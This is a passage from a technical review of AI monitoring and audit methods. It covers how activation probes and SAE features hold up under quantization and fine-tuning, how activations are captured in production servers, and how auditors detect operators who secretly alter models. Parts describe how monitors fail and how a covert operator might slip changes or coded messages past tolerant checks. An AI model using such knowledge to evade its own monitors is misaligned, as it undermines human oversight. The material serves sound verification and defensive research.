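*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested linear probes for four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan trained the probes on the original versions of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them unchanged after quantization or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Combining the models, properties, updates, six layers and five versions of each probe gave 2,520 completed tests.

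The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Change to the model | Tests | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
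| INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter on an NF4 model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

NF4 is a 4-bit format whose 16 levels suit the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights. Across all the quantization methods, only 16 of 840 tests, or 1.9%, showed a large drop. Fine-tuning caused a large drop in 43 to 54% of tests. The contrast held for any cutoff for a large drop from 0.03 to 0.07, with quantization staying below 7% and every kind of fine-tuning above 35%.

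Fine-tuning mostly moved the information to a different direction in the activations rather than erasing it. In 42 tests, probes retrained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labelled examples. He ran the same texts through the original and updated models, fitted a matrix that maps the new activations back towards the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. As a check, Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting the matrix, and the repair stopped working.

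Of the 216 cases in this experiment, 111 needed repair, and the matrix repaired all 111. The standard for success was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the score above 0.70, but the results were often much better. Probes for personal information, the worst affected, returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. An auditor would need activations from both models to fit the matrix, so the operator would have to keep the old model.

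The favourable result for quantization has limits too. The main tests all read the model's internals at the last token of the prompt, before quantization could change any generated text. The GPTQ, AWQ and 8-bit-activation tests covered only Qwen. AUC also averages over all thresholds, while a safety monitor usually works at one with few false alarms. Duan measured detection rates at such thresholds but reports them for each property with quantization and fine-tuning combined, so they don't show how much quantization alone would reduce detection.

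### Monitors that work on more than one model

Instead of repairing a probe after every update, an operator could build one that depends less on a particular model's activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, do this by describing each activation through its relation to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector, u, and do the same for each anchor, v. They then calculate the angle between the two:

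angle = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

With 300 anchors, any text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on these angles can work on another model without new labeled examples, once that model has processed the same anchors.

In the main tests, the probes kept between 85% and 99% of their advantage over chance when transferred to another model. For one set of unsafe conversations, the AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864. Some transfers failed. Transferred probes that predicted whether a mathematical solution would turn out correct scored 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than chance. A probe trained directly on that model scored 0.787, so the model did contain the information that the transferred probes failed to detect.

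Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's test with two Qwen models, using angles based on six layers. On the 3-billion-parameter model, NF4 quantization lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by an average of 3.6 points (hundredths of AUC) and that of angle-based probes by 0.3. On the 7-billion-parameter model, neither kind's AUC changed by more than half a point. Fine-tuning lowered AUC by 4.8 to 9.8 points for ordinary probes and by 0.1 to 4.2 for angle-based ones. This independent test supports Duan's main finding but suggests that quantization may harm probes more on smaller models.

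The advantage seems to come more from combining layers than from the angles. Ordinary probes read one layer at a time, and most of their loss under quantization occurred in a single layer. When Bakker and Louizos calculated angles from only one layer, the probes did worse than ordinary ones after every kind of fine-tuning on the larger model. A probe that reads several layers directly might be just as stable, but they did not make that comparison.

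Portability could help the auditor if the operator will not release the original model. He could develop a postcode probe on an open model and ask the operator to run it on the quantized one. He would still need some labelled examples from the operator's model, because the method has no built-in check for failed transfers.

### Why probes survive when many features do not

In Duan's two studies, low precision blurred most SAE features but hardly affected the probes. The quantization methods explain part of this difference. NF4 gives each small block of weights its own scale, while the simple rounding in the SAE study used one scale for a whole output channel and damaged the model much more. Neither study measured both probes and features on the same quantized model. The results agree at INT8, where both methods work well and nearly all features and probes survived.

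The thresholds are about equally strict, so they do not explain the rest. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.95, its scores follow a bell curve for each class, and quantization adds enough random noise to lower the correlation between old and new scores to 0.9. The AUC would fall to about 0.91, just short of what Duan counts as a large drop. So a probe that degraded as much as a typical non-surviving feature did would often have shown a large drop.

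The most likely explanation is that rounding adds noise to every direction in the activations, and features with weaker signals are lost in it sooner. At INT6, among the quarter of active features with the highest peak strength, 96% survived in Pythia and 92% in Gemma. Among the quarter with the lowest, 13% and 5% survived. Duan could use the features' behaviour in the original model to predict which ones would survive. Removing small weights, a different kind of compression, also blurred mostly the same features.

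Training searches for the direction that best separates the two classes, which gives the probe a strong signal. The probe still works if rounding preserves only that direction. It also sums thousands of activations, so some of their rounding errors cancel.

A feature-by-feature explanation depends on many directions surviving quantization at once. If the auditor's account of the letter depended on ten features, and each had Gemma's 81.3% chance of surviving INT7, all ten would survive only about 13% of the time, assuming independence. This estimate is probably too low, because people tend to base explanations on strong features. But it shows how an explanation can fail on a quantized model whose monitors still work. Before using an explanation developed on the original model, an auditor should check its features on the quantized one.

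### Attribution, circuits and lower-precision formats

In some SAEs, the list of active features is especially sensitive to small changes. A TopK SAE gives every feature a score and keeps only a fixed number of the highest, such as 16 out of 32,768. The feature in 17th place gets a strength of zero, even if its score is almost equal to the 16th. A tiny change in the scores can therefore swap these two features, so that one drops to zero and the other jumps from zero to its full strength.

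Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often switching off one feature changes which features are selected in the next layer. The selection changed in 74 to 89% of cases, depending on the model and layers. Weakening a feature by only 10% still changed the selection in 19 to 25% of cases. When switching off a feature changed the selection, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change in strength.

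These swaps cause errors in attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each feature in one layer affects those in the next, because the standard method assumes that the same features stay selected. Li's corrected method, which chooses the top features again, reduced the typical error from 74% to 12% of the true change for one pair of SAEs. But the corrected features were worse at predicting the model's output in a grammar test. The swaps may therefore matter more for interpreting the list of features than for the model's output.

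Li changed features deliberately and did not test rounding. But rounding also shifts the scores, so it could swap features near the cutoff. Two replays of the bank's letter at different batch sizes might give different lists of features for the same text. An SAE that keeps every positive score should be steadier, because features enter or leave its list with scores near zero. In Li's test of one such pair, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change.

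Experiments on image classifiers show directly that quantization can change attributions. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) used two common methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, to compare heatmaps of the parts of a picture that influenced a classification. Quantizing five convolutional networks largely preserved their accuracy but sometimes changed the heatmaps substantially. DenseNet-161 was the most stable, even at INT4, and EfficientNet-B0 was the most vulnerable. Language models have a different structure from convolutional networks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

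None of these experiments traced a circuit (a group of connected components that together perform a task) before and after a change in precision. A circuit depends on connections as well as features, so the probe and SAE results cannot establish whether it survives the change.

The experiments also leave out language models served in FP8 or FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. Duan's test comes closest, but it used 8-bit integers for weights and activations, and integer products normally add up exactly. FP8 rounds the weights and activations, and the H100's FP8 circuits also add the products less precisely than its BF16 circuits do. Simulated rounding of the weights doesn't reproduce this addition error. To find out how the error affects a monitor, an operator would have to run the probe with the actual FP8 kernels and compare its outputs with those from BF16 on the same tokens.

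## Observations of deployed systems: access to activations, faults and disclosure

The researchers ran the probe and SAE experiments on computers they controlled, where they could save any activation they wanted. A commercial server overwrites nearly all of its activations almost immediately. If the bank's auditor asks for the activations behind the disputed letter, the supplier probably won't have kept them. The auditor then has to rely on whatever the supplier arranged in advance to capture, on replaying the computation, or on what anyone can observe from outside.

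### Values that never reach main memory

Engineers speed up inference by fusing several operations into one kernel. The fused kernel keeps intermediate results in the small, fast memory next to each core and soon overwrites them. The vectors that pass from layer to layer usually still reach the GPU's main memory, but the attention scores, which determine how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, usually don't.

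Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, explain why. FlashAttention, the kind of kernel that the main open-source servers use by default, works through the earlier tokens in blocks. It calculates a raw score for each token in a block, uses the scores to update a running output, and discards them. The final attention score of a token with raw score S is

e^(S − L)

where L is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the raw scores. The kernel knows L only after the last block, when it has already thrown away the earlier raw scores. The full set of final scores therefore never exists anywhere on the chip.

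OrigaMI, a system for running interpretability tools inside a commercial-style server, includes a modified kernel that saves large attention scores. A token's provisional score can only fall as the kernel processes more blocks, so the kernel can keep every token whose provisional score is above a threshold and later remove any that fall below it. The final scores in a row add up to 1, so a threshold of 0.1 leaves at most ten to save per row, regardless of text length. With prompts of about 16,000 tokens, saving the scores this way made the delay between output tokens 4.9% longer, compared with 22.7% for calculating them a second time.

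### Recorded commands and divided tensors

Normally the CPU sends the GPU a separate command for each kernel. To save time, inference servers record the whole sequence of commands once, as a CUDA graph, and the GPU replays it for each new token without separate commands from the CPU. The usual inspection method is a hook, a piece of Python code that PyTorch calls when a layer finishes. Python runs on the CPU, so the replay skips the hook.

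An engineer can switch the graphs off, which slows the server, or write the capture step as a GPU operation and insert it before recording them. Changing the capture step later normally requires restarting the server, which loses the work on every request in progress. Blum and colleagues measured restarts of 28 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds with larger ones. OrigaMI avoids the restart by recording all the tools in the graph and disabling the ones not in use, which takes microseconds. Some chips, such as Groq's, follow a timetable set during compilation, so engineers would have to plan the capture before compiling.

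Activations are harder to capture from large models because each GPU may hold only part of a tensor. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a capture tool that saves the part on each GPU with a label, and other software joins the parts later. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes capturing activations during tensor-parallel inference, at three places in each layer, but its recorded tensors have a batch size of one. The activations might have been slightly different if the same text had been generated in a larger batch.

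### How capture can change the computation

Saving a model's activations can change its output. Yu and colleagues placed hooks in Qwen3-0.6B on the vLLM server and compared the model's output with and without them. Most hooks left the output identical bit for bit. Hooks on the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to produce its scores, changed the output in BF16 but not in FP32.

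The cause is an extra rounding step. Without the hook, one fused kernel can pass an FP32 value straight to the next operation, but with it the chip has to write the value to memory in BF16 first, which removes 16 of the 23 fraction bits. If the auditor replays the letter with hooks the supplier did not originally use, he could get different activations from those that produced the letter. The supplier would need to record which hooks were active, just as it records the batch size.

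Capture tools also take up memory that the server could use for requests. Blum and colleagues ran five SAEs on Llama-3.1-70B, which used 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. When they switched the SAEs off and freed the memory, the server could handle about 50 requests at once, up from 35. Batch size affects rounding, so switching a monitor on could change the wording of letters that the monitor doesn't cover. Blum and colleagues report that OrigaMI's output matched ordinary vLLM's token for token when no tool was steering the model, but that comparison covers only the text.

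### What capture costs

The public interface of vLLM 0.11.2, a version Cankaya tested, exposed only token probabilities, and hooks tended to break between versions. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes the same limited access and offers a plug-in to extend it.

vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* describes an official feature in newer versions of vLLM that saves the activations of selected layers. It reuses the code for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one. Here the small model is a dummy whose fake attention layers just store the activations in the same memory system as the cache of earlier tokens. The server then writes them to files along with the token IDs. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares the feature with ProjectDMX's own tool, DMI-Lib, and reports that DMI-Lib covers more types of tensor. Hidden states are enough for most probes, but the operator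 has to choose the layers when starting the server, so the feature can't recover anything from a letter written before then.

Two research groups have measured how much such tools slow a model down. In the table, "steering" means changing an activation as well as reading it. The results for DMI-Lib and OrigaMI come from those tools' own developers.

| Tool | Task | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
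| TransformerLens | Steering at one layer | 443% longer between tokens | Blum and colleagues |
| NNsight | Steering at one layer | 154% longer between tokens | Blum and colleagues |
| OrigaMI | Steering at one layer | 1.2% longer between tokens | Blum and colleagues |
| NNsight | Saving seven values per layer | 62% on average | Yu and colleagues |
| PyTorch hooks | Saving seven values per layer | 47% on average | Yu and colleagues |
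| DMI-Lib | Saving seven values per layer | 3.6% on average | Yu and colleagues |
| vLLM Hook | Saving every layer's hidden state, one request per second | 5 to 8 times as long between tokens | Yu and colleagues |
| TensorRT-LLM debug output | Saving every layer's hidden state, one request per second | About twice as long between tokens | Yu and colleagues |

NNsight appears to do much worse in the first test, although the task was smaller. This is probably because Blum and colleagues compared it with vLLM running CUDA graphs, while Yu and colleagues compared it with Hugging Face's less optimized software. Both groups had an interest in making existing tools look slow. But both found that tools that involve the CPU at every step slow inference substantially, while tools built into the GPU's own program slow it by a few percent. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in for probes and steering, was 8 to 44 times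 faster than existing alternatives on a single GPU in its developers' own tests.

The link between the GPU and the rest of the computer limits even good software. Yu and colleagues tested this by processing only prompts, the workload that produces activations fastest. A small set of hooks increased the running time by 13 to 32%, while all 325 hooks, including those for attention patterns, increased it by 575 to 726%.

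When activations arrive faster than the link can carry them, the operator has to slow the model or discard some of the data. With one of DMI-Lib's settings, the tool stops recording the newest requests in the batch first. An archive made this way would have gaps at the busiest times of day, and the record of the disputed letter might be missing. The auditor should ask how the capture tool behaved under overload and whether it marked missing records.

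A model's size alone does not prevent someone who controls the server from collecting its activations. In *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes modifying an inference server to collect 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters.

### Storing activations or storing a score

Saving one 4,096-number activation vector from each of 32 layers, at two bytes per number, requires 262,144 bytes per token, or about 262 gigabytes for a million tokens. In one of Blum and colleagues' tests, a server with two A100 GPUs processed about 7,400 tokens per second with Llama-3.1-8B, a model of this size. Saving these vectors at that rate would require about 170 terabytes a day.

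The operator has several options that produce less data. The figures in the next table are based on a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and four bytes for each probe score or batch size.

| What the operator keeps | Bytes per token | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One vector from each of 32 layers | 262,144 | 262 GB |
| The score of every possible next token | 256,000 | 256 GB |
| One vector from one layer | 8,192 | 8.2 GB |
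| One probe score | 4 | 4 MB |
| The batch size, for replay | 4 or less | 4 MB or less |

Saving every candidate token's score takes almost as much space as saving a vector from every layer, which is one reason to keep only the top few scores.

A probe score takes very little space, but it measures only what the probe was trained to detect. If the supplier ran a probe for harmful requests, its scores would not help the auditor find out whether the applicant's postcode influenced the refusal. With a saved activation vector from one layer, he could train a postcode probe after the complaint arrived. The batch size takes even less space than the vector and could let him recompute every activation by replaying the request, but only if the rest of the setup still exists and the replay works.

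Full storage of activations is unrealistic for a general chatbot but reasonable for a narrow, high-stakes use. If the supplier wrote 100,000 letters a year, each 1,000 tokens long, saving all 32 layers would take about 26 terabytes a year and saving one layer about 0.8 terabytes, not counting the prompts. A bank could easily afford either amount of storage.

### Probes in production

Blum and colleagues, summarizing Google DeepMind's work, report that the company has deployed probes that detect misuse in the public version of Gemini. They add that the probes' effectiveness depends on the kind of input, so different inputs call for different probes. Anthropic has tested a cascade on production traffic, in which probes that use little compute screen every request and more elaborate ones examine only the suspicious cases. If, for example, the second stage uses 50 times as much compute per request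 as the first but handles 2% of requests, the cascade uses only twice as much compute as the first stage alone.

A linear probe adds very little computation to running a model. On one layer it needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly two million times as many. Blum and colleagues tested nine monitoring and steering tools on up to four models each. The tools reduced throughput by 1.84% on average, and a single-layer probe was among those that reduced it least. An SAE on one layer increased the delay between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1%, and SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5 to 42.8%. These differences probably help explain why the reported production monitors are probes, while SAEs appear more in research and in checks before release, where speed matters less.

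These deployments show that a company that owns a model can practically read its activations in a live service, but they give outsiders no access. The companies also use the activations to look for misuse by the customer, while the bank's auditor wants to know whether the model treated the applicant improperly. If the supplier rents a closed model, it would have to persuade the model's owner to add a postcode probe.

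### Three bugs in Claude's service

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three overlapping software bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. After a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while most noticed nothing.

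The second bug came from a faulty configuration of the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers, and others got obvious syntax errors in code.

The third bug also arose on TPUs, and its history began with a mismatch in number formats. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token under greedy decoding, which should always choose that token. The model calculated token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler had converted some operations to FP32 because the TPU's vector unit handles that format directly. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token worked at different precisions.

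In a simplified example of how a token can vanish this way, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010 in FP32. BF16 numbers near 0.4 are about 0.002 apart, so the same probability rounds to 0.4004 in BF16. If one operation computes the maximum in FP32 and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that maximum, it drops the most probable token. Anthropic's actual code was more complicated, and the company's engineers added a workaround.

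In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been masking a deeper compiler bug in a routine called approximate top-k. This routine finds the most probable tokens quickly by allowing errors among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results, sometimes omitting the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The engineers switched to an exact routine and moved some operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

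This bug would have been very hard to audit. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. A hook added to record the failure might have made it disappear. The same code gave correct results on a CPU, so an auditor who replayed an affected answer there would have found a mismatch. The auditor might then have suspected the operator of serving a cheaper model, although the cause was a compiler error.

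### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users. These did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one wrong word in a long solution may still reach the right answer, so a benchmark that marks only the final answer records no error. The benchmark scores were also noisy, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms.

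Engineers also had trouble examining real failures because Anthropic's privacy rules limit their access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. The bank's applicant would want the same protection for her financial details. But an operator cannot replay a request without a readable copy, so it has to decide in advance which requests to keep and who may read them.

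After the incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems. A test on a separate machine could not have detected the routing bug, because the bug sent requests to the wrong servers. The auditor should therefore ask which server pool handled the letter, as well as which chip and software version were used.

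### Faulty chips

All three of Anthropic's bugs would affect any chip that ran the same program in the same way. Silent data corruption, by contrast, occurs when a physical defect in an individual chip causes it to return a wrong result without reporting an error. Anthropic's account describes no such case, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are.

Manufacturers remove some defects before sale by disabling faulty cores. According to Cankaya, the full H100 design has 144 cores, while the standard product runs with 132 active. The dangerous defects are those that factory tests miss or that develop later.

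Exact replay can help find hardware faults, since sound GPUs of the same model should give identical bits under identical conditions. If a second card disagrees with the first, and no kernel uses atomic adds, one of the cards may be faulty. A check that tolerates rounding differences would miss a corrupted value within the tolerance. If the fault were intermittent, even the original card might not repeat the error, and the auditor would have an output that no correct computation could reproduce.

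### What developers disclose about their chips

An outsider who wants to repeat a computation first has to know what hardware it ran on. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, looked for this information for the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. They checked each model's description page and any linked research paper or code. For more than 40% of the models, they found no sign of which chips the developers had used for training. NVIDIA was the most common provider among the rest, with signs of its hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models.

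Even the 40% may be too low. The software searched for terms associated with particular chipmakers, such as "CUDA" for NVIDIA, and could accept a strong match as evidence without looking further. Many description pages include sample code for running a model on an NVIDIA GPU, so some matches may come from that code rather than from a description of how the model was trained. But the search could also have missed some real disclosures, and it did not cover every chipmaker.

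Closed models are no better documented. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed models in its database of notable models. Public reports link both OpenAI and Anthropic to NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips, but neither company says which chips it used for which model.

These figures all concern training, but the auditor of the bank's letter needs to know which chip ran the finished model. Ríos and colleagues consider disclosure equally poor for inference but did not count it. Counting it would also be harder, because developers train a model on one set of chips, while an open model may run on dozens of companies' servers, and each company can change its hardware at any time. A statement on the model's page could not cover all of them, so the information would have to come with each response or from the operator's logs.

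### One open model, several providers

Many companies may sell access to the same open model. Epoch AI tested one such model, GLM-4.6, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Ríos and colleagues report that the model's accuracy ranged from roughly 0% to 85% depending on the provider.

They say that much of this variation comes from hardware, because different chips add numbers in different orders. That difference is very unlikely to explain the extreme scores. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score near zero suggests that the provider's system cut the answers off, formatted the prompt wrongly or returned something the test could not read. Rounding could account for a gap of about one point, as in Yuan and colleagues' tests with 500 problems, but not a gap of 85 points.

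*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more plausible list of causes for differences between providers, one that includes the prompt template, quantization, serving software and numerical variation. Quantization matters most to the auditor, because a provider can save money by using fewer bits without telling its customers. If the bank's supplier switched to a cheaper provider, the contract could still name the same model while the letters came from a noticeably worse version of it. The auditor could not tell from a benchmark score alone whether quantization or a badly formatted prompt had made the output worse.

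### Fixed-seed tests of OpenAI's service

Outsiders can test a closed model's reproducibility by sending the same request many times with the same random seed, the number that determines the pseudo-random draws. If the computation were exactly reproducible, every response would be identical. Rinberg and colleagues ran this test on OpenAI's 4o-mini, a small commercial model, by sending one prompt 1,000 times.

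They arranged the responses in a tree, in which responses share a path until their tokens first differ. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, about 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. A similar run on their own machine, with Llama-3.1-8B on vLLM, had a single continuation at 99.8% of points.

The 95% figure overstates how reproducible the service was. Once a response has diverged from all the others, it can't branch again, so every later token counts as a point with a single continuation. The figure also isn't the probability that two whole responses match, which falls as responses get longer.

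Rinberg and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two systems to the environment, since their own machine had a controlled load and OpenAI's did not. That fits the evidence on batch size, but the test compared different models as well as different systems. One model may have had more near-ties on this prompt. OpenAI might also have sent the requests to different types of chip or changed its software during the test. An outsider can't separate these explanations without knowing the chip, software version and batch size behind each response.

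A seed also works only if both programs use the random numbers the same way. Rinberg and colleagues found that when only one candidate token is left after filtering, the inference program Ollama takes it without drawing a random number. A replay program that draws one anyway will be one number ahead in the sequence from then on, and may choose different tokens even if it calculates every probability exactly.

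## Tests of audit methods against operators who may misreport

An auditor who cannot reproduce a letter exactly has to decide how large a difference to accept. The tolerance must cover honest runs on different chips and in different batches, so any dishonest change that keeps the results within it will also pass. Suppose honest runs of the bank's model give activations up to 2% apart, and the auditor accepts 3%. A supplier that secretly switched to a lower-precision number format and shifted the activations by 1% would pass every check.

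Cankaya designs his methods for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, an operator who cheats only when detection is unlikely. If an audit accepts approximate matches, such an operator might hide software changes, extra requests in the batch, or a message coded in the choice between nearly tied tokens. The auditor can measure small differences over many tokens, remove the need for a tolerance, or demand a mathematical proof.

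### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

When a service picks tokens at random, two runs normally produce different texts even if the operator is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, November 2025) removes most of this variation by having the operator and the auditor use the same random seed.

Many servers, including vLLM, sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total:

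zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the random number, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the random numbers count. The seed fixes every gᵢ. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished letter through his own copy of the model in one pass, adds the same random numbers and finds the token that should have won at each position. He then calculates

δ = z(token the auditor expected) − z(token in the letter)

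using his own totals for both. If his totals are 12.40 for "debts" and 12.30 for "income", a letter containing "debts" gets a δ of 0. If the supplier used a quantized model that put "income" ahead, δ is 0.10. Tokens that the sampling rules should have excluded get a fixed maximum score.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs, so an auditor usually can't learn anything from a single token and has to average δ over many. Karvonen and colleagues tested this averaging on three models, with about a million tokens for each setup. Their reference setup ran vLLM in BF16 on an H200, and the honest alternatives used A100s or split the model across four GPUs. They then made several unreported changes and measured how well the average δ separated the changed runs from honest ones when at most 1% of honest batches were falsely flagged.

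| Unreported change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, different GPU types |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| FP8 for the cached vectors | 1,000–5,000 tokens | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1, not 1.0 | A few thousand tokens at most | Not reliably detected |
| 1% of tokens drawn at random from the top two | Detected | Not reliably detected |

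The two failures in the last column occurred because the A100 and H200 differed enough on this model to hide the smallest changes. When the auditor's GPUs and software matched the operator's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect these changes too. Using an average that gave more weight to rare large scores also made the changes detectable on mixed hardware.

The researchers also had to decide which setups counted as honest. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the Hugging Face library instead of vLLM changed the results about as much as switching to FP8 cached vectors did, so they excluded Hugging Face from the honest group. An auditor who had to accept both libraries would probably miss the switch to FP8.

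Most of these tests involve changes that nobody tried to hide, and the researchers tuned each detector on examples of the change it had to find. In one test, however, the operator tries to evade a simpler check, which needs no seed and measures how improbable the tokens are, on average, under the auditor's model. The researchers adjusted a quantized model's temperature so that this average matched the honest one. The simpler check then did little better than chance, but the seed-based score still detected the quantization. An operator who designed a change to keep δ small might evade detection more often than the table suggests.

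For the bank, one 1,000-token letter should be enough to detect 4-bit weights, but smaller changes would require several letters. An average over several letters can't show which of them came from the altered model. The auditor also needs the operator's seed and exact sampling code. He wouldn't need them if he sent test requests with greedy decoding, but a dishonest operator might treat those requests better than ordinary ones.

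### Compressed fingerprints of activations

Even when two tokens match, the activations behind them can differ, so activations reveal a change sooner. Storing them all is expensive, and *DiFR* offers a compressed version. The operator and the auditor agree on a random matrix P with only a few rows. The operator multiplies the activation vector a by this matrix and saves the result:

f = Pa

A random projection matrix with eight rows reduces 4,096 activations to a fingerprint of eight numbers. The auditor applies the same matrix to his own activations and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random projections approximately preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so a large change in the activations remains large in the fingerprint.

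On the 8-billion-parameter models, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, detecting 4-bit weights took about four tokens, and detecting FP8 cached vectors took 16 to 20. Fingerprints also had to be larger when the operator and auditor used different hardware. Detecting the FP8 change almost perfectly on Qwen3-30B-A3B required the operator to save 0.28 bytes per token when both used H200s, but 7.25 bytes when the operator used an A100 and the auditor used an H200.

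An earlier method, *TOPLOC*, records the largest activations as a fingerprint that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Its developers report no false positives or false negatives in their tests, which included changes in precision. But Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization. The threshold is the main problem, because the same fingerprints detected quantization when they fitted a threshold to each case.

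A fingerprint shows that the letter and the activations belong together, but not that the contracted model wrote the letter. An operator could write it with a cheaper model, then run the finished text through the contracted one to get a valid fingerprint. *DiFR* argues that this would save the operator nothing, since the contracted model must still process every token. But it estimates that a model processes a finished text three to five times as fast as it writes one, so the operator might still save something. A shared seed makes this substitution much harder, because the letter must also contain the tokens that the seed selects.

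### Exact checks on a random sample

If the auditor can recompute every bit, he needs no tolerance. Cankaya asks the operator to record five things:

1. the chip model;
2. the exact weights, in the number format used;
3. how the model was divided among chips, separately for reading prompts and writing answers;
4. the software versions, including any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at each step.

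The operator also saves a hash of one activation vector from near the end of the computation. The auditor recomputes the vector and compares the hashes. If no kernel uses atomic adds and no chip is faulty, a mismatch means that something in the record is false.

Recomputing everything would cost too much, so the auditor checks a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and he checks k of them, his chance of finding at least one false record is

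P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false and an auditor checks 3,200 at random, the chance that all of them are accurate is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 0.04. The auditor therefore has about a 0.96 chance of catching the operator. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a service with a billion requests needs no larger sample than one with a million. To have the same chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in 10,000, the auditor would need to check 32,000.

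The formula assumes that a check never misses a false record. If a tolerant check caught only one false record in ten, the auditor's chance of catching at least one with 3,200 samples would fall from 0.96 to 0.27. False alarms would be a bigger problem. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the auditor would wrongly flag about 32 honest records in a sample containing about three false ones. Examining more tokens from each record could reduce the errors, but a single alarm would not prove cheating.

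The operator must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will choose. Random sampling works only against widespread cheating. If the supplier falsified one of a year's 100,000 letters, a sample of 3,200 would have about a 3% chance of including it. In the bank's case, the auditor knows which letter to check from the applicant's complaint.

### Rounding errors as evidence of the hardware

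An auditor can also use rounding errors to test what the operator says about its hardware. Suppose the operator claims to have used an H100 but used a cheaper L40S. The auditor's recomputation will fail to match the saved hash with the H100's arithmetic but will match it with the L40S's.

A hash shows only whether every bit agrees, so the auditor has to recompute the full vector for each setup he wants to test. A compressed fingerprint could guide the search by showing which changes to the assumed setup reduce the mismatch. While building his emulator, Cankaya noticed that errors from different causes roughly add up, so correcting one wrong assumption usually brought the results closer.

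Rounding evidence cannot distinguish setups that round identically, such as the two versions of the A100 in Cankaya's tests. It also identifies only the arithmetic, not the physical chip. Cankaya's emulator reproduces an A100's rounding on a CPU, and an operator could in principle do the same. Emulation is far too slow to run a whole service, so the evidence is stronger for large volumes of work than for a single record.

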